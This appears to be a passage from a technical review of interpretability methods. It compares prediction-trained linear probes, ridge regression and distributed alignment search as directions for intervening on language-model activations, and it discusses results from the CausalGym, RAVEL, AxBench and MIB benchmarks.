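| Hidden Markov: least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Hidden Markov: ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Hidden Markov: DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama: least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Llama: ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
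| Llama: DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The prediction losses for DAS come from a linear readout fitted along its directions. In both networks, the least-squares probe predicted best on the data used to fit it, but intervening along its directions had no effect. In Llama, its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The three methods' ranking on prediction in Llama is the reverse of their ranking on intervention.

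Even DAS gave only partial control. A loss of 6.4 corresponds to a typical error of about two and a half decades. Some of that error may come from gaps in what Llama had learned, since the correct answer was always the person's real birth year.

The study tried about a dozen ridge penalties and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss. This gave ridge some of the same information as DAS, but each candidate direction was still fitted to predict, so it is informative that one came so close to DAS. The ridge and DAS losses are probably a little lower than they would be on new data, because the study chose and evaluated the directions on the same data.

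As the ridge penalty grows, the probe's weight on each principal component becomes proportional to that component's covariance with the target, so a component with high variance but no covariance with the target gets no weight. Llama's top principal component had a variance of 25,570, and the best ridge probe gave it little weight.

To test whether the quiet components are effective in combination even if they are useless individually, the study ran DAS within the span of the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights in Llama. It found no direction that changed the output much, but those components held only 35% of the probe's squared weight. In the hidden Markov network, the study ran the same test on seven components that held over 99.9% of the squared weight, and again found no such direction.

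A swap along the least-squares direction in Llama is small because real inputs vary little along that direction. Judging by the variances, it moves the activation about 13 times less than a swap along the ridge direction. A larger edit might change the output where these interventions did not, but it would give later layers activations they don't normally receive, as in the interpretability illusion.

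### Why held-out accuracy catches only one failure

In Llama, testing the least-squares probe on new people would have exposed a problem. With an 80/20 split, its loss rose from 0.05 on the training people to 0.38 on the held-out people, while the ridge probe's loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. The least-squares increase is about what we'd expect from overfitting, because with 6,400 training examples and 4,096 weights, standard theory for normally distributed inputs predicts a held-out loss of $1/(1-4096/6400)^2 \approx 7.7$ times the training loss, or 0.39.

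In the hidden Markov network, the least-squares probe also had a lower loss than the ridge probe on held-out sequences (0.0004 compared with 0.0049), but was still inert. It relied on covariances that the network ignores but that recur in new sequences, and a held-out test penalises a probe only for relying on covariances that don't recur. Tuning the ridge penalty for held-out accuracy, as many researchers do, would therefore have favoured the inert probe.

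*Pretty Linear Liars* doesn't identify where these covariances come from. One component with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ accounted for 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. Its standard deviation is about a billionth, so it may be little more than rounding error.

The study tested one language model on one variable, and its theory covers only regression, whereas most probes are logistic. The theory proves that least squares can inflate quiet directions, but it doesn't prove that ridge finds the directions the network uses. By contrast, *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), which steers the properties of generated molecules, uses unpenalised regression for its steering directions and treats ridge as a tool for prediction. That may be harmless if its activation space has no very quiet directions, but intervening with both the ridge and unpenalised vectors would be a better way to choose between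 them.

### Decoder weights and signal patterns

Decoders trained on brain recordings have a related problem. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) showed that a decoder can put a large weight on a channel that carries no signal, because that channel helps cancel noise in other channels.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $h = (s+d,\; d)$, where $s$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $d$ is unrelated noise with variance 1. The weights $w = (1,-1)$ recover $s$ exactly. The second coordinate gets as much weight as the first, although truth has no effect on it.

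To find where the signal is, we can convert the weights into a pattern, which measures how each coordinate varies with the decoder's output $\hat s = w\cdot h$:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(h,\hat s)}{\mathrm{var}(\hat s)} = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top\Sigma w},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example, $a = (1,0)$. Adding $(2,0)$ to a false statement's activation gives exactly the activation of a true statement with the same noise.

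Brain researchers still use this conversion. *Decoding the Direction of Bistable Illusory Motion from Source-Reconstructed MEG Signals* uses it to find which parts of the cortex carry information about perceived motion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* interprets only the magnitude of a pattern, because the sign can depend on arbitrary factors such as how the classes are labelled.

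For a least-squares probe, the pattern $\Sigma w$ is the covariance between the activations and the target. If the target is a yes-or-no label, this covariance points in the same direction as the difference between the class means. Ridge regression approaches this direction as its penalty grows, so it moves from a rule for reading the variable towards a description of how activations change with it. In Llama, the intervention loss was lowest at an intermediate penalty.

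### Truth directions

For yes-or-no variables, the corresponding comparison is between a logistic probe and a difference of means. Marks and Tegmark explain that the two can differ when there is another feature whose direction isn't perpendicular to the truth direction. If that feature varies in the data, logistic regression tilts its weights away from the truth direction to reduce interference, while the difference of means stays on it. They prove that, under idealised conditions, logistic regression converges to $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}})$, where $\Sigma$ is now the covariance within each class. The inverse covariance gives more weight to directions with little variance.

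They trained both kinds of probe on four sets of true and false statements, then used each direction to flip the model's judgements of Spanish vocabulary in both directions. The difference of means had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, but the advantage nearly vanished in the larger model. On their scale, where 1 is a complete flip, the averages were:

| Model | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
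|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Part of the gap in the smaller model may come from the size of the edits. Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's vector so that adding it would raise that probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. This makes the logistic vector shorter than the difference of means unless the two are parallel. At an angle of 60°, it would be half as long.

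### Benchmarks that score both kinds of method

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared probes with DAS on 29 grammatical tasks. In one of them, the model reads "The guard behind the managers" or "The guards behind the managers" and has to continue with "is" or "are". They swapped activations along each method's direction and measured the change in the log odds of the two continuations. They also repeated the experiment with the correct words replaced by arbitrary ones, "dog" and "give". As with control tasks for probes, selectivity is the difference between the two results. For the largest model, Pythia-6.9B, the results were:

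| Method | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Logistic probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| First principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had by far the largest effect, but it could also push the model towards "dog" and "give". The probe was more selective than DAS in every model with at least 160 million parameters.

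DAS also had a larger effect than copying the whole activation, which is another reason to doubt its advantage. In Pythia-31M, the average effect was 5.82 for DAS, 2.44 for the whole activation and 2.22 for the probe. In one task, Pythia-14M chose correctly between "ever" and "never" only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Copying the whole activation multiplied the odds of the other word by about 1.1, but DAS multiplied them by about 245. Since the model couldn't do this task, it is very unlikely to have been using the DAS direction for it.

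Linear discriminant analysis uses the same class means as the difference of means but multiplies their difference by $\Sigma^{-1}$. In Pythia-6.9B, this multiplication reduced the effect by about 90%. For logistic probes in Pythia-70M, the effect was 1.72 without a penalty, rose to 2.70 as the penalty increased, and fell to 2.57 with a still larger penalty. Arora and colleagues did not determine why. The inflation of quiet directions could plausibly explain it, and the rise and fall resembles the ridge result in Llama.

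Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, required a direction to change one attribute without disturbing others. For instance, replacing Paris's continent with Tokyo's should make Llama-2-7B put Paris in Asia but still say that people there speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. In per cent:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
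|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS also trained to preserve other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The adversarial probe looks for a subspace whose removal stops a classifier from predicting the attribute. The benchmark focuses on prompts that the model answers correctly, so an intervention that did nothing would average about 50%, scoring 0% for changing the attribute and 100% for preserving the others. The probe's average is no better than that, and ordinary DAS scores only about 7 points higher.

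Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, measured detection and steering separately for 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models. For detection, each method had to tell whether a text expressed a concept. For steering, they added the method's direction to the activations, and a language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The average results included:

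| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The top three methods on detection are statistically tied, but their steering scores differ by a factor of more than five. Choosing autoencoder features by AUROC greatly improved detection and made steering slightly worse. The vector trained only to steer did worst, so training on interventions wasn't enough either. Prompting the model scored 0.894 on steering, well above every method in the table. A word-count classifier scored 0.914 on detection, so most of the detection scores could come from surface cues in the text. A later reply, *Steering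 LLMs?* (2026), argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, so their ranking here is in dispute.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for finding a variable by interchange intervention, but includes no probe trained for prediction. DAS did best overall, but it found little sign that models carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. Its average accuracy on this was 54% in Llama-3.1-8B and 31% in Gemma-2-2B, and in Gemma every method was at chance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition using the *MIB* benchmark, reports that non-linear methods substantially improved on the earlier results for finding variables. Those methods also need testing on networks with random weights, because non-linear maps can succeed even there.

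### When a probe predicts the effect of an intervention

Probe accuracy is a poor guide to which method will give the best direction for an intervention. Wu and colleagues tested eight methods on detection (reading activations) and steering (editing them), and the rank correlation between the two was only 0.29, which could easily be due to chance. Training data that makes probes more accurate doesn't reliably improve interventions either. Marks and Tegmark found that adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements in the training data made probes more accurate on Spanish vocabulary. But in LLaMA-2-13B, it reduced the effect of the difference-of-means direction from 0.71 to 0.26 when they tried to make the model accept false statements.

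Probes seem more useful for finding where to intervene. In two grammatical tasks in Pythia-1B, Arora and colleagues found that swaps along probe directions and swaps along DAS directions identified mostly the same words as important at each layer, although the DAS swaps had larger effects. Both results come from interventions, so they don't show that probe accuracy alone would have found the same places. Huang and colleagues found similar agreement about which attributes are hard to separate. With all five supervised methods, including the probe, changing a city's country tended to change its language too, and latitude and longitude were hard to separate.

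A quick check is to measure how much activations vary along the probe's direction. If they vary very little, the direction may be inert, though high variance doesn't guarantee that intervening on it will work. Variance can't be used to choose the ridge penalty, because it keeps rising with the penalty even after interventions start to get worse. Choosing the penalty requires running some interventions, but this takes far less computation than DAS because it doesn't require gradients through the network. In Llama, trying about a dozen penalties this way achieved 91% of the reduction in intervention loss that DAS did.
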